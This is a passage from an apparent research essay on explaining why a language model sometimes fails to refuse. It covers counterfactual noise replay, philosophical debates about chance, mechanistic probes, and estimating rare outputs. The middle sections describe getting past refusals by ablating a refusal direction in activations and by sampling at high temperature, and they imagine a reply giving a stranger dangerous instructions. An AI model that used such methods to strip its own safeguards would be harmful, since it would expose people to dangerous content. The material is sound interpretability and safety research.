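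Chatzi and colleagues recreate the original run's noise exactly by storing the state of the random number generator at each step. Ravfogel and colleagues work from the text alone. Many noise values could have produced the same text, so they draw a set at random from those that fit. For each token in the text, they draw its winning total (logit plus noise) from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. They then draw a total below the winning one for every other token in the vocabulary, and subtract the logits to get the noise. If the new text is longer than the old one, the extra tokens get fresh noise.

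The fifth reply's first token would still have been "Okay" with probability 1/3. In that case, the remaining noise would have produced the same reply word for word, without a refusal. Otherwise, the reply would have started with "I", and the later noise would have been applied to logits for a different prefix. If that noise behaved roughly like fresh noise, the probability of a refusal would be 0.9. The overall probability of a refusal is then about 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6, well below the 0.85 for new samples.

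### The case for counterfactual stability

Both groups defend the construction by citing a property called counterfactual stability. Under this property, another token can replace the one drawn only if the change multiplied the other token's probability by a larger factor than the drawn token's. In Chatzi and colleagues' example, a model draws "A" when "A" has probability 0.6 and "B" has 0.4. If a change raises "A" to 0.7 and lowers "B" to 0.3, the draw should still be "A", because the change favoured it.

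With two tokens, stability alone determines the answer. The new wording makes "I" more likely, so no run that drew "I" could switch to "Okay". All 100 states that give "Okay" under the new wording must therefore be among the 300 that give it under the old one. A run that gave "Okay" under the old wording thus has a 1/3 chance of giving it under the new one, whatever the noise distribution.

The property also keeps the new text close to the old. Chatzi and colleagues show this with a story by Llama 3 8B, a small open model. In the original, Captain Lyra searches for an island that grants wishes and ends up alone. The researchers renamed her Maeve in the opening sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few tokens. With the old noise, it stayed the same for longer, but Maeve then got her lost love back. Deleting the word "trusty" from the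 description of her ship changed only the last few words.

They also replaced random tokens in the answers to 2,000 user questions and regenerated the text that followed. For both models they tested, replayed noise gave text closer to the original than fresh noise did. A sampler that uses a single random number per token, and isn't guaranteed to be stable, also gave closer text than fresh noise, though not as close as the Gumbel sampler's. These results show that shared randomness preserves text, but they can't show that the preserved text is what the model would have written, since there is no record of that to compare it with.

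Ravfogel and colleagues also use the theory of choice to argue for Gumbel noise. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model in which each option has a fixed value plus independent random noise, and a person picks the option with the highest total. With more than two options, this model produces softmax probabilities only if the noise is Gumbel. Anyone who accepts Thurstone's model for softmax sampling therefore has to accept Gumbel noise. But Ravfogel and colleagues say they rely on Thurstone as a precedent, and a language model's sampler doesn't have to work this way.

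Both papers acknowledge that other constructions are also stable and may give different counterfactuals. Chatzi and colleagues add that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and that top-k and top-p sampling can break the guarantee.

Stability also holds only for tokens, while the sender cares about refusals. Suppose a reply opened with "Okay but" and refused. Under the new wording, it would have a 2/3 chance of opening with "I" instead, and one in ten replies that open with "I" does not refuse. This reply would therefore have roughly a 7% chance of losing its refusal, even though the new wording makes refusals more common.

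### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Replayed noise can also show what a changed model would have written instead of an existing text. Ravfogel and colleagues used it to test techniques meant to change one aspect of a model and leave the rest alone. With MEMIT, which overwrites individual facts, they edited one copy of GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome and another to place koalas in New Zealand. They also tested instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, and methods that steer a model's internal signals, for example towards truthfulness.

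For each editing technique, the original model continued 500 Wikipedia openings unrelated to the edit. The noise behind each continuation was then inferred and replayed in the edited model. If the edit had been perfectly targeted, the edited model would have reproduced every continuation, but all of the techniques changed some of the text. For example, the instruction-tuned model described an Egyptian weightlifter as a squash player. MEMIT changed the least, about 10 to 15% of the text.

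Changing the prompt almost certainly had side effects, because the same logits and the same sampling noise always produce the same text. The size of those effects is less certain. One different token early in a sentence can alter everything after it, so a small shift in probabilities may change the wording a lot. A different sampler would also have changed different sentences.

The researchers also looked at 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. When they replayed the noise, 54.6% of the new versions mentioned Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris. Other details changed. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues note that this could be a side effect of the edit or a result of the model's existing associations with Rome. A developer who edits a model to refuse more often could run the same test on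 the fifth reply, and on harmless replies that should not change.

### Three readings of a language model

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that the Gumbel method rests on an unclear view of what a language model is. On what he calls the idealised reading, the token is drawn truly at random, with no hidden number behind it. On the literal reading, the model runs on a deterministic machine, where a pseudo-random generator produces a number that determines the token. Simmons treats even an ordinary coin this way, as being in a "heads-causing" or "tails-causing" state before it lands.

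The Gumbel-based reading is somewhere in between. Like the literal reading, it includes the workings of the sampler, but it assumes that one can replace the sampler without changing the model. This assumption is a problem for a reply that already exists. If the server produced the fifth reply by drawing one number between 0 and 1 and looking up the matching segment, it used no Gumbel noise, so the inferred noise could have produced the reply but didn't. The objection is weaker for text from Chatzi and colleagues' own sampler, which used the noise they replay.

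Some uses of the method start from text that was written without Gumbel noise, such as students' essays. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) infer noise that would have led a language model to write a student's essay. They then replay it with a prompt that asks for a different score, so that students can see an improved version of their own work. The noise here serves only to control how similar the new essay is to the original, and multiplying it by a larger factor keeps the two closer.

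Beckers thinks the Gumbel method in general builds in a preference for outputs close to the actual one, which helps with some tasks and hinders others. It helps in follow-up work he cites, which uses shared noise to compare models with fewer samples. But it makes it harder to find a small rewording that would have restored the refusal, because that requires a similar prompt to produce a very different output. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) likewise warns that the method always increases the probability of the token actually observed. In the worked example, it raises the probability of "Okay" from 1/10 to 1/3.

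### Running the model afresh

Beckers's alternative is to run the model on the new prompt and treat the result as one thing it might have produced. He calls this the simple semantics:

```
P*(y* | y, x, x*) = P(y* | x*)
```

Here x is the actual prompt, y the actual output, x* the other prompt and y* a possible output for it. The asterisk on P marks a counterfactual probability. Since y does not appear on the right-hand side, the fifth reply's actual opening does not affect the answer. The chance that the reply would have opened with "Okay" is 0.1, and the chance that it would have been a refusal is 0.85.

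*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) treats an actual outcome as showing only how a chance process behaved given the causes it actually had. The whole prompt is among the causes of every token in a reply. Changing one word of the prompt therefore changes the causes of every token, so none of the actual draws shows what the model would have sampled under the changed prompt.

The answer is therefore about what might have happened. Beckers gives the example of a patient who receives no treatment and does not recover. A deterministic causal model must specify whether she would have recovered with treatment, while his own models allow for either outcome. Similarly, in the simple semantics, the fifth reply has a 0.85 chance of being a refusal under the new wording, but there is no further fact about whether it would have been one.

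One might object that this only predicts what a new sample will do. Beckers accepts that the counterfactual probabilities are the same as those for a new sample, but says they mean different things. He makes the same point about a coin in the earlier paper. Asking what would happen if Alice flipped it again is asking about a future flip, not the one she has just made. On his view, the sender can estimate the counterfactual probabilities by sampling the new wording many times, although none of those samples is the fifth reply.

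The assumptions give these answers for the first token:

| Assumption | What carries over from the fifth run | Chance of "Okay" again |
|---|---|---|
| Output frequencies only | Unknown | Anything from 0 to 1/3 |
| Idealised reading | Nothing | 1/10 |
| Gumbel-based reading | One noise value per token | 1/3 |
| Literal reading, number unknown | One random number | 1/3 |
| Literal reading, number known to be 0.83 | The number 0.83 | 0 |

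The literal rows are based on the assumption that the sampler picks "I" when its random number between 0 and 1 is below a cutoff, which is 0.7 under the old wording and 0.9 under the new one. A third of the numbers that produce "Okay" under the old wording are above 0.9 and would still produce it under the new one. This run's number was 0.83, so the new wording would have produced "I".

### The argument between the readings

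Beckers argues against the literal reading by imagining a model that takes its seed from the clock. Someone prompts it on Tuesday and asks what a different prompt would have produced. The answer would be entirely different if the question also supposed it was Wednesday, although the day has nothing to do with the request. Beckers concludes that literal counterfactuals are useful only for one exact implementation. He adds that computer scientists normally interpret programs with random steps without considering how the machine generates its random numbers.

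The literal answer could still be right, since a person who asks about Tuesday can keep the day fixed. But the seed may be hard to keep fixed, because a longer request takes longer to type and a slightly later time could give an unrelated seed. If so, the best estimate even on the literal reading is 1/10, the same as under the simple semantics.

Against the Gumbel method, Beckers argues that it adds assumptions beyond stability. His example, which he takes from other researchers, has three possible outcomes. Translated into openings, "I" has probability 0.3, "Okay" 0.4 and "Sure" 0.3, and the model draws "Okay". A different prompt would have made "Okay" impossible and given "I" a probability of 0.4 and "Sure" 0.6. Stability rules out neither of the two, yet Gumbel noise shifts the probabilities towards "Sure". A sampler with one random number gives different answers again, depending on the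 order in which it lists the tokens:

| Method | Chance that the reply would have opened with "I" |
|---|---|
| Fresh run | 40% |
| Gumbel noise | 35% |
| One number, order "I", "Okay", "Sure" | 25% |
| One number, order "Okay", "I", "Sure" | 100% |
| One number, order "I", "Sure", "Okay" | 0% |

Ravfogel and colleagues prefer Gumbel noise to a single number because of this sensitivity to order, and the table supports their choice. It also supports Beckers, because the model's probabilities give no reason for the answer to be 35% rather than 40%.

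For people who do want stability, Beckers proposes adding it to the simple semantics by discarding the outcomes that stability forbids and rescaling the remaining probabilities. This works with any sampler, but it can change the model's overall probabilities. In the toy model, a run that drew "I" would certainly draw it again under the new wording. A run that drew "Okay" would switch to "I" with probability 0.9, because stability forbids neither token. Averaged over all runs, the probability of "I" under the new wording is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, but the model's actual probability is 0.9. Shared noise gives the correct average, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9.

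The simple semantics also has an odd consequence. Suppose the sender had typed an extra space, and this had left every probability unchanged. With shared noise, the fifth reply would have been the same word for word, but on the simple semantics it would have been a refusal with probability 0.75, just because the prompt was not exactly the same. Many people will feel that a change that doesn't affect the probabilities shouldn't affect the reply, an intuition philosophers have been arguing about since the 1970s.

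### Morgenbesser's coin

The standard case comes from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin* (Goodsell, 2021) describes it this way. Someone tosses a truly random coin, and while it is in the air you decline to bet on heads. It lands heads. It seems obvious that if you had bet, you would have won. Michael Slote, who published the example in 1978, disagreed, because the coin might have landed differently if you had bet.

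Slote's view has uncomfortable consequences. Goodsell describes a rival who wins a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance. If Slote is right and the draw was random, the rival would almost certainly have lost had you scratched your nose a moment earlier. In *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, Phillips (2007) describes someone who narrowly misses a plane that then crashes because of random events. It is natural to think the plane would have crashed with him on board.

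In *Morgenbesser's Coin*, Loewenstein finds only one explicit argument for the common intuition, from Ahmed's *Out of the Closet*. Ahmed argues that the bet is causally irrelevant to the coin, so it makes no difference to how the coin lands, and that if it makes no difference, the coin would still have landed heads.

Loewenstein rejects the last step. To evaluate a counterfactual, we normally go back to just before the change, make the change and let events unfold from there. If the toss is truly random, it can then come out either way, even though the bet does not affect it. Loewenstein suggests that the intuition that it would come out the same comes from everyday events, whose outcomes, unlike a fair random coin's, are usually almost certain once all the details are in place. If a basketball shot had a 99.9% chance of going in, it would almost certainly still have gone in if someone in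 the crowd had coughed.

Goodsell argues against the intuition with infinitely many isolated coins that all happen to land heads. Call a pattern normal if it has infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails. By Morgenbesser's reasoning, any given coin would still have landed heads if the others had landed in a normal pattern. But the others land in a normal pattern exactly when all the coins do, since adding one coin doesn't change whether there are infinitely many heads and tails. So the coin would still have landed heads if all the coins had landed in a normal pattern. The same reasoning applies to every coin, so they would all have landed heads, which is impossible in a pattern with infinitely many tails.

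The argument assumes that necessarily equivalent suppositions have the same consequences, which most but not all philosophers accept. It also requires infinitely many coins, but a reply has finitely many tokens. It therefore counts against Morgenbesser's reasoning as a general principle, but doesn't produce a contradiction in any actual run.

Those who keep the intuition have to say which facts stay fixed. Lewis considered giving some weight to similarity with what actually happened. Schwarz objects that this doesn't reliably work, because a world where you bet on heads and the coin lands tails also resembles the actual one in some ways, such as your not winning. Counterfactual stability raises a similar question, since a reply can have the same first word as the original but differ in whether it refuses. Noordhof proposes holding fixed the facts that are probabilistically independent of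 the change. The more common proposal is to hold fixed those that are causally independent of it. Loewenstein points out that this causal proposal defines counterfactuals in terms of causes, so philosophers who accept it can't also explain causes in terms of counterfactuals, as Lewis hoped to do.

### What counts as the coin

In a language model, the random event could be either the number the sampler draws or the token it outputs. If the sampler draws a number and then uses it to look up the token, the prompt doesn't affect the number, just as the bet doesn't affect the coin toss. Anyone who shares Morgenbesser's intuition should then say that the number would have been the same under the new wording, and that the first token would have been whichever one that number selected.

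If the token itself is the random event, the prompt sets its probabilities and so is unlike a bet. Loewenstein discusses a closer parallel, in which Susan presses the button that tosses a coin, and it lands heads. The question is whether it would have landed heads if Lucky had pressed the button. The rule about causal independence does not keep the result fixed here, because pressing the button causes the toss. Loewenstein objects that the chance of heads is the same whoever presses it, so there is no good reason to treat this case differently from the bet. The extra space in the prompt is likewise one of the token's causes but leaves its probability unchanged.

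Beckers's theory matches Morgenbesser's view of the coin. In Beckers's models, anything that does not causally depend on the change keeps its actual value, so the coin still lands heads. He reruns every token only because every token depends on the prompt. He disagrees with Chatzi and colleagues about whether a model's causal structure includes a random number as well as a token.

If the server does produce such a number, 1/3 seems a better answer about the fifth reply than 1/10, provided that the rewording would not have changed the seed. If a truly random process chose the token directly, there would be no number to hold fixed, and 1/10 would be the better answer. The dispute about the extra space would remain.

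### Whether the random number explains the reply

Suppose the provider's records show that the first random number was 0.83. Together with the later numbers, this completes the deterministic account of the fifth reply. Like the seed, the number has no inherent connection to refusal. If the prompt had been a recipe request, 0.83 might have decided between "Preheat" and "Start". It affected whether the model refused only because the network put the boundary between "I" and "Okay" at 0.7.

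The explanation also depends on the arbitrary order in which the sampler lists the tokens. If "Okay" came first, it would cover the line from 0 to 0.3, and 0.83 would select "I", even with the same probabilities and random number. Gumbel noise avoids this because each value belongs to a particular token. Noise of 1.5 for "Okay" and 0.2 for "I" selects "Okay" in any order. Keeping only the seed fixed may not avoid the problem, because a generator that assigns noise values in list order would give 1.5 to "I" if the two tokens swapped places.

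The number is more useful for answering the sender's question about wording than for explaining why the model didn't refuse. In the original order, the more suspicious wording would have changed the first word to "I" if the number was 0.83, but left it as "Okay" if it was 0.95. To find out whether the model would then have refused, someone would have to run it on the new wording with the rest of the recorded numbers.

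## Explaining the refusal probability instead of the sample

The random number selected "Okay" only because of where the network had put the boundary between the two openings, which suggests explaining the boundary instead of the sample. Studying the network might explain why "Okay" had a probability of 0.3, but not why the sampler drew it. On this proposal, a mechanistic explanation should be about the output distribution, which here means the refusal probability of 0.75.

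This proposal doesn't require Woodward's stronger claim that nobody can explain more about a chance event than its probability. It matters for a large share of prompts. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) took ten samples per prompt from four reasoning models on six tests of behaviour, including one of refusal. Depending on the model and the test, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some samples but not in others.

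### Adding up the refusing texts

The refusal probability is the total probability of all the complete texts that refuse:

```
P(refusal | x) = Σ P(y | x), over every text y that refuses
P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)
```

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of one possible reply, including the end token. Each factor comes from a forward pass and the sampler settings. Given a rule for what counts as a refusal, the sum has an exact value, but a real model has far too many possible replies to compute it.

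Researchers sometimes add up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusals instead. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) define the refusal probability this way in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a study of models that refuse harmless requests. When they trained a small model on a mixture of ordinary answers and refusals, its refusal probability for ordinary requests, such as describing how a hurricane forms, reached about 10% during the early and middle phases. A list of complete refusals can only underestimate the true probability, because it leaves out every other refusal the model could give.

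A list of refusal openings can count replies that don't refuse and miss some that do. If we count every toy reply that starts with "I" as a refusal, we get a probability of 0.70, which is close to the actual 0.75. But this includes 0.07 for replies that don't refuse and misses 0.12 for refusals that start with "Okay". Howard and colleagues compiled a list of refusal openings for each of their seven models, and the lists still missed between 2.5% and 20.3% of the models' refusals under greedy decoding. Most of the missed replies deflected the request, pushed back against it or refused in words that were not on the list.

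### What sets the gap between two logits

Most language models are transformers. At each token's position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, its activations, and each component of the network adds something to that list. Some components bring in information from earlier tokens, and others transform what is already there. At the end, the network compares the final activations with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary to produce the logits. The gap between two logits is therefore a sum with one term per component:

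```
z("I") − z("Okay") = h · (w_I − w_Okay) = Σ_c h_c · (w_I − w_Okay)
```

Here h is the final list of activations, h_c is what component c added to it, and w_I and w_Okay are the vectors for the two tokens. (The network also rescales the activations just before this step, and the usual approach treats the scale as fixed.)

In the toy model the gap is 0.85. Suppose that the components responding to the risky subject matter contribute 1.5, those responding to the sender's innocent purpose contribute −0.9, and all the others together contribute 0.25. We can then work out what would happen if some of these were different:

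| Change at the first step | Gap | P("I") | Refusal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Add 1 to the gap | 1.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Remove the risk contribution | −0.65 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Remove the purpose contribution | 1.75 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Remove both | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

This is the sort of explanation Woodward asks for, since it identifies what the probability depends on and how it would have differed.

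The contributions add up as logits but not as probabilities. Adding 1 to the logit gap raises a probability of 0.70 to 0.86, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. Removing the risk contribution therefore lowers the probability of "I" by 36 percentage points if the purpose contribution is still present, and by 29 points if it has already been removed. So there is no single answer to how many of the 70 points come from the risky subject matter. In a real network, removing a component also changes what the later layers compute, so its term in the sum may be a poor estimate of its total effect. To measure that effect, researchers have to remove the component and run the network again.

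The gap is also only a proxy for refusal. Adding 1 to it raises the probability of "I" by 16 points but the refusal probability by only 8, because a reply refuses with probability 0.9 if it opens with "I" and 0.4 if it opens with "Okay". If both openings led to refusal equally often, changing the gap would not affect the refusal probability. A full explanation of the 0.75 refusal probability also has to explain the 0.9 and the 0.4, which depend on many later forward passes.

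Researchers can look for a pattern in the activations that goes with refusal in general, instead of following every component. In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues took the average activations on prompts that chat models refused and subtracted the average on prompts that they answered. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction r in the space of activations. Replacing each activation h with h − (h · r)r removes that direction, and this reliably disabled refusal with little damage to the models' other abilities. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that such interventions work less reliably in reasoning models and typically lowered those models' scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%.

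### Temperature and the first few tokens

The refusal probability also depends on the temperature. Howard and colleagues took prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding and drew ten samples for each at temperature 2. Most samples were still refusals, but between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal.

They looked more closely at one model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose refusals nearly all open the same way. On prompts that it refused under greedy decoding, 43% of the samples at temperature 2 diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens, as we would expect if each of the four tokens had about a 0.87 chance of matching. About half of the diverging samples matched no known refusal opening, and the rest switched to other refusal wording. Lu and colleagues analyse only the first token, citing earlier work which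 found that it largely determines whether a reply is safe.

Internal features associated with refusal were also active less often in the first few response tokens at temperature 2 than at temperature 1, while a comparison set of features did not change. Temperature has no effect on the forward pass over the prompt. It changes which token the sampler draws, and that token changes the activations that follow. The drop in activity is therefore at first a result of the draw rather than the cause of the missing refusals, though it may well make a refusal less likely from then on.

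Howard and colleagues propose a remedy, refusal-gated decoding, that doesn't change the network. The system generates a reply greedily and checks its opening against the list of refusals. If the reply keeps matching, the system returns it. Otherwise, it discards the text and samples from the original prompt at the high temperature. On average, this raised the share of greedy refusals that survived at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. If the toy model's greedy reply were a refusal with a listed opening, the gate would raise the refusal probability from 0.75 to 1 and make the fifth reply impossible, without changing any logits. An explanation of the 0.75 is therefore incomplete unless it includes the decoding method as well as the network.

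The same study found that refusal is predictable before any token is sampled. Given only the activations at the prompt's last token, a simple linear classifier ranked a randomly chosen prompt that the model would refuse above one that it would not at least 99.2% of the time. The wording of a refusal forms late in the forward pass. When the researchers converted Qwen2.5's intermediate activations into token predictions, "sorry" became the top prediction only at block 22 or 23 of 28. But the classifier predicted whether the greedy reply refuses, not how probable refusal is, so prompts with refusal probabilities of 0.75 and 0.99 could both count as refused.

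### Whether the network also represents the unchosen reply

The first forward pass gives "Okay" a probability of 0.3 even on runs where the sampler draws "I", so the activations represent the opening that wasn't sampled. It is less clear whether they also contain information about what would follow each opening, such as the refusal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. If they do, researchers might be able to estimate the refusal probability from the activations without generating any replies.

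In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through networks of numbered points. Each puzzle had two correct paths and one decoy, and the three shared no intermediate points. The researchers compressed the activations on the puzzle's text into a short code and measured its mutual information with each path, which is how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the path. When a model went on to give one correct path, the code held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. On puzzles with longer paths, which the model solved only 60% of the time, the ratio fell to 1.45.

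How far ahead the information reached depended on the task. In sentences from an artificial grammar, it dropped to about a fifth by the tenth token ahead, but in the path puzzles it stayed high and sometimes grew. These are averages over many puzzles, and the method cannot show what a model represented on any one of them.

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), Zur, Geiger and colleagues studied Llama 3.2 3B, a model closer to the ones people use, as it reasoned through maths problems. They built on *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which tracked how the probabilities of final answers change with each new token. Zur and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict those probabilities from Llama's activations. They then trained a second probe on the activations of another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the same text.

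The comparison with Gemma helps separate information specific to Llama from clues in the text about the likely answer, which any capable model could pick up. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, where 0 is perfect, the probe on Llama's activations had an error of 0.11, compared with 0.19 for the probe on Gemma's and 0.85 for always betting on the most common answer. So most of the predictive information was available from the text, but Llama's activations seem to have held something more about Llama's own possible answers. The experiment covered only ten problems, and Llama and Gemma may also differ in how easily a linear probe can extract the same clues.

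### What a successful probe shows

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that a network's activations contain information about a possible future, that the network computes that future, and that the information affects what the network does next. Evidence for one does not establish the others. A successful probe supports only the first, and only if the probe could not have derived the answer some other way.

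Sion's own experiments show how hard that condition is to meet. Gemma 4 31B had to choose between two branches of a small graph, and the experiments tested whether a probe could identify a point on the branch the model did not choose. In the first version of the task, the target was the point with the lowest reward in the prompt in all 300 trial graphs, so a program could find it without considering any path. In a later version, a probe that could identify the chosen path could infer the other by elimination. The toy model has the same problem because it has only two openings, so anyone who knows that the reply began with "I" also knows that the alternative was "Okay".

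In the main test, whose design was fixed in advance, the probe identified the target in both graphs of a matched pair 2.0% of the time, compared with about 2.8% for guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice. Sion then built pairs that were identical in the model's choice and in the information about the candidates, but differed in which unchosen candidate led onwards. The probe was right 52.1% of the time on these pairs, against 50% for guessing. Sion does not conclude that the model lacked such representations, because the result shows only that this probe, trained in this way, did not find them. Still, these results should make us cautious about claims that language models consider the replies they do not give.

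To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) does this for decisions to use a tool, such as a search engine. Probes could predict the decision before the model had written any visible reasoning, and pushing the activations in the corresponding direction changed both the reasoning and the decision. A push of similar size in an unrelated direction never changed the decision. Zur and colleagues found that the timing of such a push matters. In one problem, they could often steer the model towards a different answer until it wrote the word "loss", after which they almost always failed.

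The direction that helps predict a behaviour may also differ from the one that helps recognise it. Kortukov and colleagues trained one probe on activations from the whole reply and another only on activations from the final answer, where the behaviour had already happened. The second probe was much worse at predicting the outcome from partway through the reasoning. A signal that a reply is already refusing is therefore a poor substitute for one that predicts refusal.

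None of this could explain why the fifth reply in particular lacked a refusal. Even a perfect probe, read at the end of the prompt, would have given 0.75 in all five runs. It could have given a different figure for the fifth reply only after the sampler had drawn "Okay".

### Predicting better than sampling

An explanation of a distribution needs to be tested, and the obvious comparison is with sampling, which estimates the refusal probability without explaining it. If someone has a detailed account of why a model refuses 75% of the time, but can predict the refusal rate for a new prompt no better than by sending it a few times, the account adds little. A reasonable standard is that the explanation should predict probabilities better than sampling does with the same amount of compute.

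The probability of a single token is easy to compute. One forward pass gives the toy model's 0.7 and 0.3 exactly, while a thousand samples would give them only to within about three percentage points. The sum over whole replies is harder to compute.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has made a version of this standard its main goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that every network has an explanation from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling can. For the same computing time as 1/ε² samples, the algorithm's error should satisfy

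```
(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of a single sample
```

A sampled reply fits this form if we treat the sampler's random numbers as the input and set the output to 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The average output is then the refusal probability. If that probability is 0.75, the variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. With the compute needed to sample 100 replies, the algorithm would have to estimate the refusal probability to within about 4.3 percentage points. With the compute for 10,000 replies, it would have to be within about 0.43 percentage points.

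So far, an "explanation" could pass by just stating the answer, 0.75. ARC prevents this by adding a second input, the context, which here would be the prompt. The algorithm has to be accurate on average over randomly chosen contexts, and the explanation can't be much longer than the network's list of parameters, so it has no room for a table of answers to every prompt.

ARC also requires the estimate to be mechanistic, meaning roughly that the algorithm deduces it from the network's structure. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the first hundred inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic algorithm would count those hundred inputs but infer nothing from them about the rest, because it has no structural reason for treating them as alike. Likewise, it would not predict another refusal after a thousand in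 a row unless it also had a structural explanation for them.

This requirement matters because a probe might otherwise pass, but ARC admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". For refusal and the other tests with free-form replies, the probes that Kortukov and colleagues trained were typically off by 0.1 to 0.2. At a prefix with an even chance of refusal, that is about as accurate as 4 to 16 complete samples, and it takes only one forward pass. But the researchers trained the probes on probabilities estimated by sampling, so the probes summarise many earlier samples and don't explain the probabilities. Beating sampling therefore seems necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

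ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations either. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as unreadable, so that only the algorithm could use it. The sender could then have an accurate prediction for every rewording of the request and still not know, in any ordinary sense, why the model refuses three times out of four. ARC's results so far are for systems much simpler than chat models, including small networks with random parameters. In 2026, it launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for such networks.

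### Estimating rare outputs

Knowing the structure should help most when the outcome is very rare. ARC gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a one-in-a-million chance of holding, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing even one would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition separately with about three million samples in total. A model that almost always refuses a certain request presents the same problem, since ordinary testing would show only refusals.

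Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two approaches on transformers with one, two or four layers. They estimated the probability that a random input would make a particular rare token the model's most likely next token. The true probabilities, which they got from about 4.3 billion runs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

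Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare token more likely, then weights each result to correct for the change. Activation extrapolation uses ordinary inputs but models the activations. In its main version, Wu and Hilton split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare token, so it is likely to fail when such inputs are hard to find.

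*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that treating uncorrelated parts as independent tends to make estimates too high. Its alternative method divides the rare event into steps. The method keeps the sets of activations that come closest to producing the token, generates variations on them, raises the threshold and repeats. If each of five steps has a one-in-ten chance, the overall probability is one in 100,000. The paper also introduces a way of scoring estimates that still works when a method returns zero, as importance sampling often does for the rarest tokens.

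When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the stepwise method did clearly better than the older one on two of the three models and about as well on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate, which may suit someone checking for catastrophic failures.

Both studies used greedy decoding, so the randomness came from the choice of input, not from the sampler. Their figures are probabilities of a single token over random inputs, whereas the sender wants the probability of a kind of reply to one fixed prompt. Applying the methods here would mean treating the sampler's random numbers as the input and following them through hundreds of tokens, a much larger task than in either study.

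### The investigator's objection

Someone investigating an incident may find an explanation of the refusal probability irrelevant. Suppose the fifth reply gave a stranger dangerous instructions, and the investigator has to report what happened in that reply. An explanation of why the refusal probability was 0.75 applies equally to the four replies that refused, so it may not seem to answer a question about the fifth.

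The best reply is that the run has a distribution after each token as well as at the prompt. The refusal probability was 0.4 after "Okay" and 0.1 after "Okay so". These figures are about this case, since a run that opened with "I" would never have reached either prefix. Each figure also has its own mechanistic explanation. The investigator could ask which components made "so" more likely than "but" after "Okay", just as they could for the first token.

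Real runs can differ in this way very early. Kortukov and colleagues compared two replies that one model gave to the same request. When the reasoning began "Okay, so I need to", the probability of compliance after the first sentence was 70%, and when it began "Alright, so I need to", it was 40%. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that if they kept a model's whole chain of thought fixed and sampled only the final answer, the outcome varied much less, and in gpt-oss-20b it hardly varied at all. An investigator who has the reasoning text therefore has most of what distinguished that reply from others to the same prompt.

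The probability of refusal given the prompt also matters to the investigator. Zur and colleagues note that a wrong answer to which a model gives a 1% chance calls for a different judgement from one that it is certain to give. Similarly, two models could produce the same harmful text even though one had a refusal probability of 0.999 and the other 0.05. The first model's reply was a rare draw, and a lower temperature or a separate filter might be enough to prevent another. The second model's reply was its normal behaviour, and its developer should probably retrain it.

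The draw of "Okay" remains unexplained, but an investigator can probably accept that. Knowing why "Okay" was drawn this time would not prevent any future incidents, whereas some could be prevented by lowering its probability or making refusals more likely after it.

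## Finding where a run turned away from refusal

The worked example assumes a refusal probability after each opening, but an investigator with a real transcript has to measure it. The usual method is to cut the run off at some point, have the model write many new endings from there, and count how many refuse. Repeating this at points along the run gives a curve, and a sharp fall in the curve is a turning point, where the run turned away from refusal.

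### The refusal probability of a prefix

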